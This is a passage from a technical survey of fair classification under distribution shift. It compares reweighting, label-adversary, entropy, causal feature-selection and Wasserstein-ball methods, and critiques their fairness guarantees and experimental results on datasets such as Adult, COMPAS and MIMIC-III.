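Removing the constraint from the adversary's problem wouldn't be enough, because the adversary would still be maximizing the loss. In the original four-cell population, the accurate rule's loss is the same whatever the weights on the cells, so maximizing it wouldn't steer the adversary toward the weights that make the rule unfair. The method needs a second adversary that maximizes the gap, like the one in the inner part of Mandal and colleagues' method. This would be practical with AgnosticFair's bumps, because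 the second adversary's linear programs would have only one unknown per bump (200 in the experiments).

Du and Wu's algorithm does not require the learner to satisfy the fairness constraint under every permitted weighting, so it does not support their claim that the approach guarantees fairness for every distribution within the permitted error. It does offer some protection, because the learner's step penalizes unfairness under the adversary's latest weights. The classifier therefore has to stay roughly fair on a series of shifted populations, though probably not on the most damaging ones.

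### How AgnosticFair performed

Du and colleagues tested AgnosticFair in 2020 on the full Adult data (45,222 people) and a Dutch census (60,420 people). Both tasks were to predict high income, with gender as the protected attribute. The Adult training set contained 80 percent of the people who worked for private companies and 20 percent of everyone else, and the test set contained the rest. The Dutch training set contained 80 percent of married people with children and 40 percent of everyone else. The classifiers were logistic regressions, and the table gives test results averaged over 20 runs.

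| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult parity gap | Dutch accuracy | Dutch parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 80.0% | 0.15 | 79.5% | 0.19 |
| The same with a fairness constraint | 75.3% | 0.09 | 70.1% | 0.10 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 77.7% | 0.12 | 77.4% | 0.12 |
| AgnosticFair without fairness constraint | 82.9% | 0.13 | 81.6% | 0.22 |
| AgnosticFair | 76.3% | 0.02 | 72.1% | 0.04 |

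Ordinary fair training met the target gap of 0.05 on the training data but not on the test data. AgnosticFair met it on both and was slightly more accurate. A version with the robust loss but an unweighted fairness constraint had a gap of 0.07 on Adult, with an accuracy of 78.9 percent, so weighting the constraint reduced the gap. When the training and test data came from the same population, AgnosticFair was about as accurate and fair as ordinary fair training.

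Even a valid guarantee over the bumps wouldn't explain the results under shift, because the Adult test population lies outside the set it would cover. A person outside the private sector was four times as likely to be in the test set as in the training set, and a private-sector worker was a quarter as likely, so the weights needed to reproduce the test set differ by a factor of 16. For two people who differ only in type of employer, bumps of width 1 allow a factor of at most 2.7. The low gap on this data set is encouraging, but no theorem guarantees it.

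The shift was also a fairly mild test of fairness. Selection depended on type of employer in the same way for men and women, so the make-up of both groups moved in the same direction. A change in only one group, like the one that opens the gap in the four-cell population, would be a harder test.

### Counting who entered the training data

Du and Wu's first algorithm uses an unlabeled dataset from the target population. It treats the training data as selected from that population and assumes that the probability of selection, $p(x,a)$, depends on covariates and group but not on the label. The correct weight is then proportional to $1/p(x,a)$. The algorithm estimates $p$ for each combination of covariates by dividing the number of people with that combination in the training data by the number in the unlabeled dataset. The adversary may then move each estimate up or down by at most $\varepsilon$.

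A symmetric margin on $p$ allows a much wider range of weights for people who are rarely selected. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, someone with an estimated chance of 0.7 gets a weight between 1.25 and 1.67, and someone with a chance of 0.3 gets one between 2.5 and 5. The wider range is reasonable because the data contain the least evidence about people who are rarely selected.

The size of the margin comes from an existing bound on the error of such counts:

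$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2m' + \ln(1/\delta)}{p_0 N}}$$

where $m'$ is the number of distinct combinations in the training data, $N$ is the size of the unlabeled file, $p_0$ is the share of the rarest combination in the target, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. For a file of 1,000 people from the shifted four-cell population, with $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.21. In a table with 40 columns, some combination will occur only about once in the file, so $p_0 N$ is about 1. With 10,000 distinct combinations the margin is then about 3.5, and a margin of 3.5 on a probability excludes nothing.

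Demographic parity doesn't require any of this estimation, because the learner could constrain the acceptance rates in the unlabeled file directly. The weights are useful for the loss and would be useful for equalized odds, which Du and Wu left to future work.

In their experiments, they selected training data by education or marital status. From the first 35,000 Adult records, they kept 70 percent of people with at least ten years of education and 30 percent of the others, and they tested on the remaining 10,222 records. For the Dutch data, they kept 75 percent of married and 25 percent of unmarried people. The table gives test results averaged over 20 runs.

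| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult parity gap | Dutch accuracy | Dutch parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78.8% | 0.12 | 68.2% | 0.10 |
| The same with a fairness constraint | 76.2% | 0.10 | 66.2% | 0.10 |
| First algorithm, unweighted constraint | 78.8% | 0.10 | 68.8% | 0.08 |
| First algorithm | 78.2% | 0.04 | 69.1% | 0.04 |
| Second algorithm, unweighted constraint | 77.7% | 0.10 | 68.1% | 0.10 |
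| Second algorithm | 76.8% | 0.02 | 67.6% | 0.04 |

All the methods with a fairness constraint had gaps below 0.05 on the training data, but only the two with weighted constraints stayed below 0.05 on the test data. This is expected for the first algorithm, since its weights come from the target's own covariates. The second algorithm's result is more surprising. The selection rates imply that restoring the test population would require weighting people with less education by 1.73, and unmarried people in the Dutch data by 1.86. If $\rho = 0.4$ limits each cluster's weight to between 0.6 and 1.4, both test populations lie outside the set of weights the algorithm was trained to withstand.

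About three quarters of the people in the full Adult data set earn no more than $50,000, so a classifier that rejects everyone is right about 75 percent of the time and has no parity gap. The second algorithm was less than 2 percentage points more accurate than that. With a smaller radius of 0.2, its accuracy was 75.6 percent and its gap was 0.01, close to the result of rejecting everyone.

### An adversary that chooses labels

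Rezaei and colleagues also use unlabeled target records, but their adversary doesn't choose weights. It chooses the missing labels. Let $p(x,a)$ now be the classifier's predicted chance of a positive label, and $q(x,a)$ the chance that the adversary assigns. For equal opportunity, the training problem is

$$\min_p \max_q \ \mathbb{E}_T\big[-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)\big] + \mu\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_T[q\,p\,\mathbf{1}_{a=1}]}{g_1} - \frac{\mathbb{E}_T[q\,p\,\mathbf{1}_{a=0}]}{g_0}\right)$$

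where $g_a$ is the share of the target that belongs to group $a$ and has a positive label. The first term is the log loss on the target if the adversary's labels are right. The second is the difference in true positive rates under the same labels, multiplied by a fairness weight $\mu$.

Two conditions keep the adversary realistic. On the source records, its labels must reproduce certain averages of the real data, such as the average income among people with a positive label. On the target records, its labels must give each group the right share of positive labels, $g_a$. That share is unknown, so the method first trains a version without the fairness term and estimates $g_a$ from that version's predictions.

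Without the fairness term, the solution has a simple form. The log-odds of a positive label are

$$\frac{P_S(x,a)}{P_T(x,a)}\;\theta^\top x$$

where $\theta$ is a vector of learned coefficients. Predictions therefore become less certain for people who are rare in the source. If a kind of person is equally common in both populations and the prediction is 88 percent, the same coefficients give only 55 percent for someone ten times as common in the target. Importance weighting would instead give the few such people in the source ten times the influence on training. Rezaei and colleagues chose their approach because it avoids those large weights.

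With the fairness term, the prediction has no formula, so a binary search finds it for each person, given the coefficients. Gradient steps then adjust the coefficients, using source records to match the averages and target records to match the group shares. For a fixed $\mu$ the problem is convex, so these steps reach the global optimum. An outer binary search looks for the $\mu$ at which the difference in true positive rates is zero, assuming that this difference changes steadily with $\mu$ near zero. The method is simpler for demographic parity because the constraint applies directly to the target records.

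The difference is zero only under the adversary's labels, though, and many labelings can match the same averages. If, in the original four-cell population, the chance of a positive label rises by 0.1 in group 1's upper stratum and group 0's lower stratum and falls by 0.1 in the other two cells, the shares of positive labels in each stratum, in each group and overall stay the same. But the accurate rule's true positive rates, which were both 0.8, become 0.9 and 0.7. A method that matched only these averages couldn't distinguish a gap of 0 from a gap of 0.2. Matching more detailed statistics would narrow the range of possible gaps, but estimating those statistics would require more data.

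The experiments used four data sets: COMPAS (6,167 people), German credit (1,000), drug use (1,885) and cardiac arrhythmia (452). The researchers projected each data set onto its first principal component, the combination of covariates along which people vary most. They then drew source and target samples with probabilities that followed two bell curves along this component, one for each sample. In the mildest setting, the curves were the same. In the other two, the source's curve had a different centre and was half or a third as wide as the target's. Each sample contained 40 percent of the data, and the researchers repeated every setting ten times.

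Their method had the lowest average equal opportunity gap in 10 of the 12 settings. In four of those ten it also matched or beat the best competitor's error. The picture differed by data set:

- On COMPAS, it had the lowest gap, but two simpler methods came very close, apparently because the artificial shift happened to make fairness easier.
- On German credit, its average gap was the closest to zero in every setting.
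- On the drug data, its gap was high under the mildest shift and lower than the others' under stronger ones.
- On arrhythmia, it had the lowest gap and slightly more errors.

The arrhythmia samples had only about 180 people. If half had a positive label and the genders were balanced, the margin of error on a single measured gap would be about 0.2. Small differences between methods on that data set are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

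The two stronger settings were also ones in which importance weighting should perform poorly. If the samples followed the bell curves exactly, the source would be so narrow that the weights would have an infinite second moment. The comparison with weighted methods therefore gives little evidence of how those methods would perform under gentler shifts, such as a change of centre alone.

Rezaei and colleagues estimated the densities from the first two principal components and added a small constant to avoid extreme ratios. On the drug data, their method was very sensitive to the accuracy of these estimates, and using two components worked much better than one. The test favoured this approach because the researchers had created the shift along the first component, whereas a lender wouldn't know which two directions to use for the estimates.

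### Fifty unlabeled records

*Fairness under Covariate Shift* deals with the case where only a few target records are available, 50 in the main experiments. Kernel density estimates are hopeless with so few people and so many covariates, so it trains a second neural network to stand in for the ratio of source to target. The objective combines three terms:

$$\text{source loss} + \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in T} e^{-v(x_i)}\,H(x_i) + \lambda_2\, W$$

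Here $m$ is the number of target records, $v$ is the second network's estimate of how common a kind of person is in the source relative to the target, and $H$ is the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which is largest for a prediction of 50 percent. The last term, $W$, is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' representations in the target. A person's representation is the set of values that the classifier's early layers compute for that person.

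The classifier is trained to minimize the total, while the second network is trained to raise the entropy term. The second network is constrained so that $v$ averages 1 over the target records and $1/v$ averages 1 over the source records, because any true density ratio satisfies both conditions.

The entropy term pushes the classifier towards confident predictions for people who are rare in the source, whereas Rezaei and colleagues' method moves predictions for such people towards 50 percent. Confidence helps if people with similar covariates nearly always have the same label, because the boundary then falls in a gap between clusters of people. If labels are noisy, as with loan repayment, there is little reason for confident predictions.

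The theory behind the entropy term has the same weak point. It bounds the target loss by the source loss plus a constant times the weighted entropy. The constant must be at least as large as the ratio of a label's true probability to its predicted probability. If 20 percent of applicants of a certain kind repay but the classifier predicts a 1 percent chance of repayment, the constant must be at least 20. Lowering the entropy can therefore raise the constant the bound requires, but the algorithm treats the constant as a fixed setting. On held-out data, the ratio stayed below 5 for all but a few people.

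The third term makes the groups' representations similar in the target data, which requires no labels. If the representations have the same distribution, any classifier built on them accepts equal shares of both groups. This is demographic parity, but the experiments measured equalized odds. The two criteria conflict when the share of positive labels differs between groups, and exact matching would then rule out even a perfect classifier.

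Matching representations can also do harm when only one group's covariates shift. The early layers then map the shifted group onto the region where the other group lies. The labeled training data in that region come almost entirely from the unshifted group, so the classifier applies what it learned about that group to the shifted one. In a test of such a shift, adding the entropy term reduced the error on the drug data from 35.9 to 31.9 percent and the equalized odds gap from 0.08 to 0.01. On the arrhythmia data, the improvements were smaller than the variation between runs.

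With a shift in both groups, the averages over 50 runs were:

| Data set | Error | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.8% | 0.08 |
| Arrhythmia | 29.7% | 0.08 |
| Communities and Crime | 34.5% | 0.33 |
| Drug use | 32.9% | 0.00 |

The result for drug use looks too good. The error varied by only about 0.14 percentage points between runs and the gap was almost exactly zero, as would happen if the classifier gave nearly everyone the same answer. On Communities and Crime, the gap of 0.33 is too large to call fair. The Adult result is the most convincing, and the entropy term mattered a great deal there, since the error was 23.8 percent without it at the same fairness setting.

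The paper's generalization bound doesn't depend on the variance of importance weights, which the paper claims as an advantage, but one term depends on the number of target records instead. With 50 records, 95 percent confidence in that term and $\lambda_1 = 1$ (the value used for Adult), the term alone is 0.58, when the largest possible loss is 1. The evidence that 50 records are enough therefore comes from experiments.

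### Dropping the features that shift

A causal graph can make target data unnecessary. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, use a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. It includes an extra variable for the place or time the data come from, with arrows to everything that may differ between source and target. The method then looks for a set of features $S$ that meets two conditions:

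- Given $S$, the chance of a positive label is the same in source and target.
- Within each group, the distribution of $S$ is the same in source and target. For equalized odds, this must hold within each combination of group and label.

If such a set exists, the method uses Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm to train a fair classifier on the source with only those features. Fairness carries over because, within each group, these features have the same distribution in both populations. For demographic parity and for equal true positive or equal true negative rates, the paper proves that this classifier has the lowest worst-case error of any fair classifier over all targets that meet the conditions.

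The second condition is very restrictive, and it makes the method handle covariate shift by discarding the covariates that shift. For demographic parity, it directly requires that the distribution of the chosen features within each group stay fixed. For equalized odds, it has the same consequence when the group is one of the features. If the chance of a label given the features and the distribution of features given the label both stay fixed, then each group's share of positive labels and its distribution of features must stay fixed too. Only the group sizes can then change, and that cannot alter a fixed classifier's fairness gaps.

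This works when the classifier can do without those covariates. In the paper's example of diagnosing flu, some clinics measure body temperature less reliably than others. Temperature is a symptom of flu, not a cause, so a classifier can ignore it and use age and exposure risk. In simulations with a large shift, this classifier kept its accuracy while one that used temperature did not. With a small shift, ignoring temperature reduced accuracy for little benefit.

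The method fails when the shifting covariate directly affects the label. In the four-cell population, the stratum determines the chance of a positive label, and the distribution of strata changes within group 1. Keeping the stratum as a feature violates the second condition, while dropping it violates the first because group 1's share of positive labels falls from 50 to 32 percent. No set of features meets both conditions, so the algorithm returns no classifier. In a similar example from Singh and colleagues, one group's values of a feature rise by an unknown amount $\gamma$ in the target, and the average prediction for that group rises in proportion. A predictor with no gap in the source can therefore have any gap in the target, depending on $\gamma$, and source data contain no information about $\gamma$.

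Returning nothing is better than returning a false guarantee, but the method then leaves out many of the cases a lender would worry about. It also relies on the graph being right. Without labeled target data, only its condition for demographic parity can be tested. The search for features can also take a lot of computation, since 20 features have about a million subsets, though discarding weak predictors first reduces the number.

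The main experiment predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from 24,852 hospital stays in the MIMIC-III database. The researchers removed half the women from the source data, which lowered their share from 40 to 25 percent. They also deleted blood urea nitrogen test results from half of the target records to simulate doctors ordering the test less often, so their method leaves out that test. The table gives medians over 50 runs. The second column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises as a classifier ranks patients better. The third is the largest difference between one sex's error rate and the overall rate among patients with the same label.

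| Method | Ranking quality | Fairness violation |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.626 | 0.040 |
| Selected features | 0.651 | 0.037 |
| All features, fair training | 0.620 | 0.019 |
| Selected features, fair training | 0.645 | 0.019 |

Singh and colleagues report that their method reduced the fairness violation by 47 percent, a figure that compares the second row with the fourth. But ordinary fair training on all the features reached the same violation of 0.019. Selecting features improved the ranking but had no measurable effect on fairness. This is unsurprising, because a change in the share of women doesn't affect equalized odds, and the deleted test results were equally likely to belong to men and women. Making a test rarer only for women would have been more informative.

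### The methods on the same data

*Fairness under Covariate Shift* also ran Rezaei and colleagues' method and Mandal and colleagues' method on its shifted data sets. The results for Adult, using a version with 2,213 people, were:

| Method | Error | Difference in accuracy between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 17.7% | 5.8 points |
| Mandal and colleagues | 22.5% | 6.1 points |
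| Rezaei and colleagues | 33.6% | 11.9 points |
| Importance weighting (KLIEP) | 20.8% | 4.4 points |
| Importance weighting (LSIF) | 19.4% | 6.7 points |
| Weighted entropy | 14.8% | 3.0 points |

KLIEP and LSIF estimate density ratios without first estimating each population's density. Both versions that used them also penalized differences between the groups' representations.

Mandal and colleagues' method made more errors than an ordinary network and was no fairer as measured by the difference in accuracy, though it doesn't try to control that difference and used no target data. The drop of about 5 points in accuracy is consistent with what Mandal and colleagues reported in 2020.

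Rezaei and colleagues' method did worst in this comparison, although it had the lowest gap in most settings of its own tests. The most likely reason is that it had too few target records. Its original experiments used 40 percent of each data set to estimate the target's density, while this comparison used 50 people. Its error fell when the researchers supplied more target records, but the weighted entropy method stayed ahead. The ranking therefore holds for a lender with a handful of recent applications but may not for one with thousands.

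Two newer results bear on the weak points of these methods, but neither settles how the methods now compare. When unlabeled records are plentiful, Liu and colleagues' 2026 estimator for unbounded density ratios might replace the kernel density estimates that Rezaei and colleagues' method depends on. Konti and colleagues' 2025 method, like AgnosticFair, needs no target data. These two methods can't be ranked by comparing AgnosticFair's gap of 0.02 on Adult with the newer method's limit of 0.19, because the first figure is a parity gap between men and women, the second applies to racial gaps in true and false positive rates, and the shifts differ.

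## People unlike any in the training data

Reweighting the training data cannot add a kind of person who never appears in it, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

Suppose a lender's records contain applicants aged 25 to 60, and its classifier accepts everyone up to 60 and rejects everyone older. The classifier accepts every person in the records, so under any weights both groups have an acceptance rate of 1 and the parity gap is zero. If older people then begin to apply, and 30 percent of group 1's applicants but none of group 0's are over 60, group 1's acceptance rate falls to 0.7 and the gap rises to 0.3. Training on reweighted data can't prevent this, because cutoffs of 60 and 90 give identical decisions on the records and so have the same loss and the same gap under every set of weights.

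The harm depends on how many newcomers there are. If they make up a share $u_a$ of group $a$ in the target, the group's acceptance rate is

$$R_T(a) = (1-u_a)\,R_w(a) + u_a\,R_{\text{new}}(a)$$

where $R_w(a)$ is a reweighted rate from the source and $R_{\text{new}}(a)$ is the rate among the newcomers. They can move the group's rate by at most $u_a$, so a guarantee of $\tau$ under every reweighting becomes $\tau + u_0 + u_1$ in the target. If 1 percent of each group is new, that adds only 0.02. In the lender's case it adds 0.3, all of which the classifier uses up.

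A Kullback–Leibler ball also excludes any target population that contains a kind of person the source lacks, because the target's divergence from the source is then infinite. Ehyaei and colleagues give this as a reason to measure how far people have moved rather than how much their weights have changed.

### Moving people instead of reweighting them

The Wasserstein distance, the smallest average cost of turning one population into another, has the formula

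$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[\,c(z,z')\,\big]$$

Here $z = (x,a,y)$ is a person before the move, $z'$ is the same person after it, and $c$ is the cost of the move, such as the change in the person's age in years. The plan $\pi$ specifies who moves where, and it must start from $P$ and end at $Q$. A ball of radius $\rho$ contains the distributions whose distance from the training data is at most $\rho$.

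Suppose the lender has 50 records from each group, and in each group ten people are 60, ten are 59 and the rest are younger. Making the ten 60-year-olds in group 1 a year older puts them above the cutoff. This adds 10 years in total, or an average of 0.1 years per person on file. A ball with a radius of 0.1 therefore includes a population with a gap of 0.2, although no reweighting of the same records produces any gap.

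The two cutoffs, which gave the same result under reweighting, give different results under the ball. With a cutoff of 90, a 60-year-old has to age by 31 years to be rejected, so the same budget moves only a third of one person across the cutoff, and the worst gap is below 0.01. Training against the ball therefore pushes the boundary away from people in the records. It offers less protection to people far outside the range of the records, because the radius limits the average movement. At a radius of 0.1, one person in a hundred can age by ten years, or ten in a hundred by one year.

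### Logistic regression against a ball

Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, trained logistic regression against the worst population in such a ball. Their cost has three parts:

$$c = \lVert x - x' \rVert + \kappa_A\,|a-a'| + \kappa_Y\,|y-y'|$$

The constants $\kappa_A$ and $\kappa_Y$ reflect how much one trusts the recorded groups and labels. Every population in the set must also have the same number of people in each combination of group and label as the training data. The adversary can still change one person's label if the constants are finite and it makes the opposite change to another person's label. Infinite constants restrict it to changing the features, as in the balls that Ehyaei and colleagues use.

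Let $p(x)$ be the predicted chance of a positive label and $\beta$ the vector of coefficients. The training problem is

$$\min_\beta \max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{log loss}] + \eta\,\Big|\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x) \mid y=1, a=1] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x) \mid y=1, a=0]\Big|$$

The second term is a proxy for the equal opportunity gap that compares the groups' average log-probabilities among people with positive labels. Du and Wu's adversaries avoid unfair populations, but this adversary has no incentive to, because it maximizes loss and unfairness together.

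The logarithm keeps the problem convex, so standard software can find the global optimum. The true gap jumps whenever someone crosses the decision boundary, and a gap in average probabilities is smooth but not convex. A gap in log-probabilities isn't convex either, but it uses the same terms as the log loss, which is $-\log p(x)$ for a person with a positive label. Adding the penalty therefore multiplies this loss by $1 - \eta/\hat p_{a1}$ in one group and $1 + \eta/\hat p_{a1}$ in the other, where $\hat p_{a1}$ is the share of all records that belong to group $a$ and have a positive label. If $\eta$ is no larger than the smaller of the two shares, neither factor is negative and the sum stays convex.

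The fairness penalty is therefore a mild form of reweighting. Taskesen and colleagues set $\eta$ to half its largest permitted value. With that setting, if both groups have the same number of people with positive labels, the program minimizes the larger of two weighted losses. One weights people with positive labels by 1.5 in group 0 and by 0.5 in group 1, and the other swaps these weights.

When only features can move, guarding against every population in the ball adds a multiple of $\rho\,\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ to the loss, where $\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ measures the size of the coefficients. This is a penalty on large coefficients, a standard remedy for overfitting. Moving someone by one unit raises that person's log loss by at most $\lVert\beta\rVert_*$, and the increase per unit approaches this limit only far from the boundary. The adversary therefore does best by moving a tiny share of people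 an enormous distance, which produces an odd population.

The penalty on unfairness gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose a quarter of the records fall in each combination of group and label, so that $\eta = 0.125$. A classifier that gives everyone a 50 percent chance has a log loss of 0.69 and no gap on any population, so the best classifier's objective is at most 0.69. Its gap in log-probability can still be as large as 0.69/0.125, or about 5.5, which is the difference between predicted chances of 90 percent and 0.4 percent.

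Taskesen and colleagues trained on 150 records at a time, with $\kappa_A = \kappa_Y = 0.5$. The table gives average test accuracy and the equal opportunity gap. The last column gives results for an existing fair support vector machine with no protection against shifted populations.

| Data set | Ordinary regression | With fairness penalty | With penalty and ball | Fair support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
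| Drug use | 78%, 0.08 | 78%, 0.08 | 78%, 0.03 | 78%, 0.10 |
| Adult | 80%, 0.08 | 80%, 0.06 | 79%, 0.06 | 78%, 0.08 |
| COMPAS | 65%, 0.25 | 65%, 0.24 | 58%, 0.11 | 58%, 0.12 |
| Arrhythmia | 63%, 0.17 | 62%, 0.12 | 61%, 0.07 | 61%, 0.08 |

The ball reduced the gap on three of the four data sets. But on COMPAS and arrhythmia, the support vector machine reached nearly the same gap at the same accuracy. The robust method's gaps had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07, so only the large differences are meaningful.

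The drop on COMPAS is partly due to how the researchers chose the radius. Using held-out source data, they kept the radii that gave accuracy above a threshold, then chose the one with the smallest gap in log-probability. The threshold was 73 percent for COMPAS, compared with 95 or 97 percent for the other data sets.

All the test records came from the same populations as the training records. The experiments therefore show that the ball helps when data are scarce, which was the paper's main focus, but not whether it helps on a shifted population.

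### Auditing a classifier by its distance from people

The same idea can measure the worst gap of a finished classifier. Taskesen and colleagues worked this out for equal opportunity, and Ehyaei and colleagues extended it in 2025 to demographic parity and equalized odds. To raise group 0's acceptance rate relative to group 1's, the adversary moves rejected members of group 0 just across the decision boundary into acceptance, and accepted members of group 1 just across it into rejection. Moving anyone else, or moving anyone further, wastes the budget. The largest possible increase in the gap is

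$$\max_{0 \leq \xi_i \leq 1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \omega_i\,\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i^{\,q}\,\xi_i \leq \delta^q$$

where $d_i$ is person $i$'s distance to the boundary, $\xi_i$ is the fraction of that person's weight that moves, and $\omega_i$ is 1 divided by the group's share of the data. The sum covers only the people worth moving. For equalized odds, groups split by label replace the groups.

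This is a knapsack problem, where the task is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Because the adversary can move a fraction of a person, it can solve the problem by sorting people by gain per unit of budget used and moving them in that order until the budget runs out. With the lender's data, $q = 1$ and a radius of 0.2 years, the budget is 20 years. The adversary uses 10 years to move the ten 60-year-olds in group 1 and 10 to move five of the 59-year-olds, which creates a gap of 15/50, or 0.3.

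The same amount of movement changes a small group's acceptance rate more than a large group's. If members of one group making up 1 percent of the whole population move across the boundary, the group's acceptance rate changes by 2 points if the group is half the population, but by 10 points if it is a tenth. Ehyaei and colleagues also conclude that small groups are more exposed when $q = \infty$, where each person may move by at most $\delta$, but they base this on a simplified bound. Their exact formula for that case adds up the share of each group that lies near the boundary on the relevant side, and it does not depend on group size.

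The exponent $q$ matters as much as the radius. Take two groups of equal size whose single covariate follows the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier that accepts everyone above the average. The ordinary gap is zero, and the worst gaps are:

| What $\delta$ limits | $\delta = 0.01$ | $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance ($q=1$) | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Root mean square distance ($q=2$) | 0.07 | 0.33 |
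| Each person's distance ($q=\infty$) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The gaps for $q = 1$ and $q = 2$ are large because many people lie so close to the boundary that a tiny change would move them across it. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, for small radii, the added gap in such cases grows at least as fast as $\delta^{q/(q+1)}$. If nobody lies within some fixed distance of the boundary, the added gap grows only as fast as $\delta^q$.

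The worst gap in a ball can therefore be much larger than the gap an ordinary shift produces. If everyone in group 1 moves up by a tenth of a standard deviation, the gap rises to 0.04. The average movement over both groups is 0.05, so the audit needs a radius of 0.05 with $q = 1$ to cover this shift. At that radius, the worst gap is about 0.40.

A simple formula gives each person's distance to a linear classifier's boundary. For a neural network, Ehyaei and colleagues use Newton's method to search for the nearest boundary point. If the search stops at a farther boundary point, it overestimates the distance, and the audit understates the worst gap.

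### What the audit certifies

An audit of a sample should also give information about the population the sample came from. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that if the sample is large enough and $\delta$ exceeds $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$, the worst gap over the ball around the sample is very likely at least as large as the true gap in the source population. This holds for every classifier in the class at once, so it covers a classifier trained on the same data.

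The theorem probably doesn't apply at the main experiment's sample size. With 1,000 records and $\delta = 0.01$, it requires the constant $\alpha$ to be below about 0.32, but in the proof $\alpha$ is a product whose first factor is at least 96.

The theorem also concerns the source population, not a shifted one. Ehyaei and colleagues suggest adding $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$ to the radius to cover shifts as well, but the proposition they cite limits how pessimistic the audit can be. It doesn't show that the audit is pessimistic enough. A safe radius is the size of the shift plus the sample's distance from its population. By a bound in their appendix, this distance shrinks very slowly as records are added when there are many covariates. With ten covariates and $q = 2$, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many records.

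In the main experiment, they drew 1,000 applications for home equity credit, trained a support vector machine, and compared its worst gap over the ball with its gap on the full data set. Over 10,000 repetitions, the worst gap typically exceeded the full-data gap, as it should. This supports the audit as protection against sampling error, even at a radius that the theorem probably doesn't cover. The full data set was the population they sampled from, so the experiment included no shift.

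### A limit from the spread of the density ratio

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* asks how much a given classifier's gap can grow if the shift stays within a known limit. For demographic parity between two groups under covariate shift, its answer is

$$\Delta_T \leq \Delta_S + \sum_a \sqrt{\beta_a (1-\beta_a)\,\text{Var}_S[r_a]}$$

where $\beta_a$ is now the group's acceptance rate in the source and $r_a$ is the density ratio within the group. The proof is short. The ratio averages 1, so the change in a group's acceptance rate equals the covariance between the ratio and the decision. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the variance of a yes-or-no decision is $\beta_a(1-\beta_a)$. Groups with acceptance rates near one half are therefore the most sensitive.

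In the earlier four-cell shift, with ratios of 0.4 and 1.6 in the two halves of group 1, the variance is 0.36, so the bound is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.36}$, or 0.3, which is exactly the gap that opens. The bound is looser for a bell curve that moves in one group, when the classifier accepts the upper half of the source:

| Shift in standard deviations | Actual gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
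| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 3.66 |

The bound still holds when the density ratio has no upper limit, as is the case here, but it is useless for large shifts. It also assumes that every kind of person in the target population occurs in the source population, so it doesn't apply to the lender's older applicants.

One of the paper's applications is to people who change their features to be accepted. Suppose features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cutoff is 0.5, and only members of one group can raise theirs, by up to 0.1 at first. Under the paper's assumptions about who succeeds, 5 percent of the group crosses the cutoff. The printed bound on the increase in the gap is only 0.017, because the formula is missing a square root. With the square root restored, the bound is 0.13.

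The paper's separate bound for label shift multiplies the change in each group's share of positive labels by the difference between the group's true and false positive rates. For the earlier medical test, with the disease rising from 30 to 50 percent in one group, this gives $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, which is again the exact change. A more accurate classifier has a larger difference between the two rates, so its parity gap is more sensitive to label shift.

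The researchers tested the bounds on about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from ten features, with separate cutoffs for men and women. A statistical test suggested that the states differed mainly in their covariates, while the change within a state from 2014 to 2018 looked more like label shift. The researchers therefore used the covariate bound for classifiers moved from one state to another, and the label-shift bound for 2014 classifiers applied to 2018 data.

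For shifts over time, the label-shift bound was higher than the actual change in the parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. For shifts between states, the covariate-shift bound was useful only for some choices of cutoffs. According to the paper, neither bound covers a mixture of the two shifts, and one can't simply combine them without knowing the population in between.

The covariate bound is useful only to someone who can put an upper limit on the variance of the density ratio in advance. Anyone who already has covariates from the target population can run the classifier on them and count the acceptances, so they don't need the bound.

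### Distances, labels and the radius

A Wasserstein ball makes sense only if its distance measure does. If a dataset records age in years and income in dollars, an unscaled distance treats a difference of one dollar as equal to a difference of one year. Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes the units but still equates a 13-year age difference, say, with some difference in income.

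Categories are harder still, because the nearest point on the boundary may describe an impossible person, such as one with 0.4 of a previous conviction. Taskesen and colleagues say they chose a lower accuracy threshold for COMPAS because most of its columns are categorical. Ehyaei and colleagues allow any distance between features, so a user can assign a large distance to impossible changes. They also show how to compute the worst gap when many people lie exactly on the boundary, but their certificate assumes that this never happens. If 5 percent of applicants share one profile, some classifier's boundary will pass through it, and the assumption fails.

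A ball also allows $P(y \mid x,a)$ to change. In the four-cell population, suppose moving a person between strata counts as a distance of 1. Producing the shift in group 1 means moving 150 of every thousand people, so the radius has to be 0.15. The worst demographic parity gap in this ball is 0.3, the same as in the target, whereas the bounded reweightings that include this target have a worst gap of 0.6. The ball's worst gap is smaller because its radius limits the total movement across both groups, so the adversary can't push both to the extreme.

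Keeping the number of people with each label fixed does no harm in this case. The target lies outside the ball because group 1's share of positive labels falls from 50 to 32 percent. But if the 150 people move and keep their labels, the resulting population is inside the ball and has the same acceptance rates as the target.

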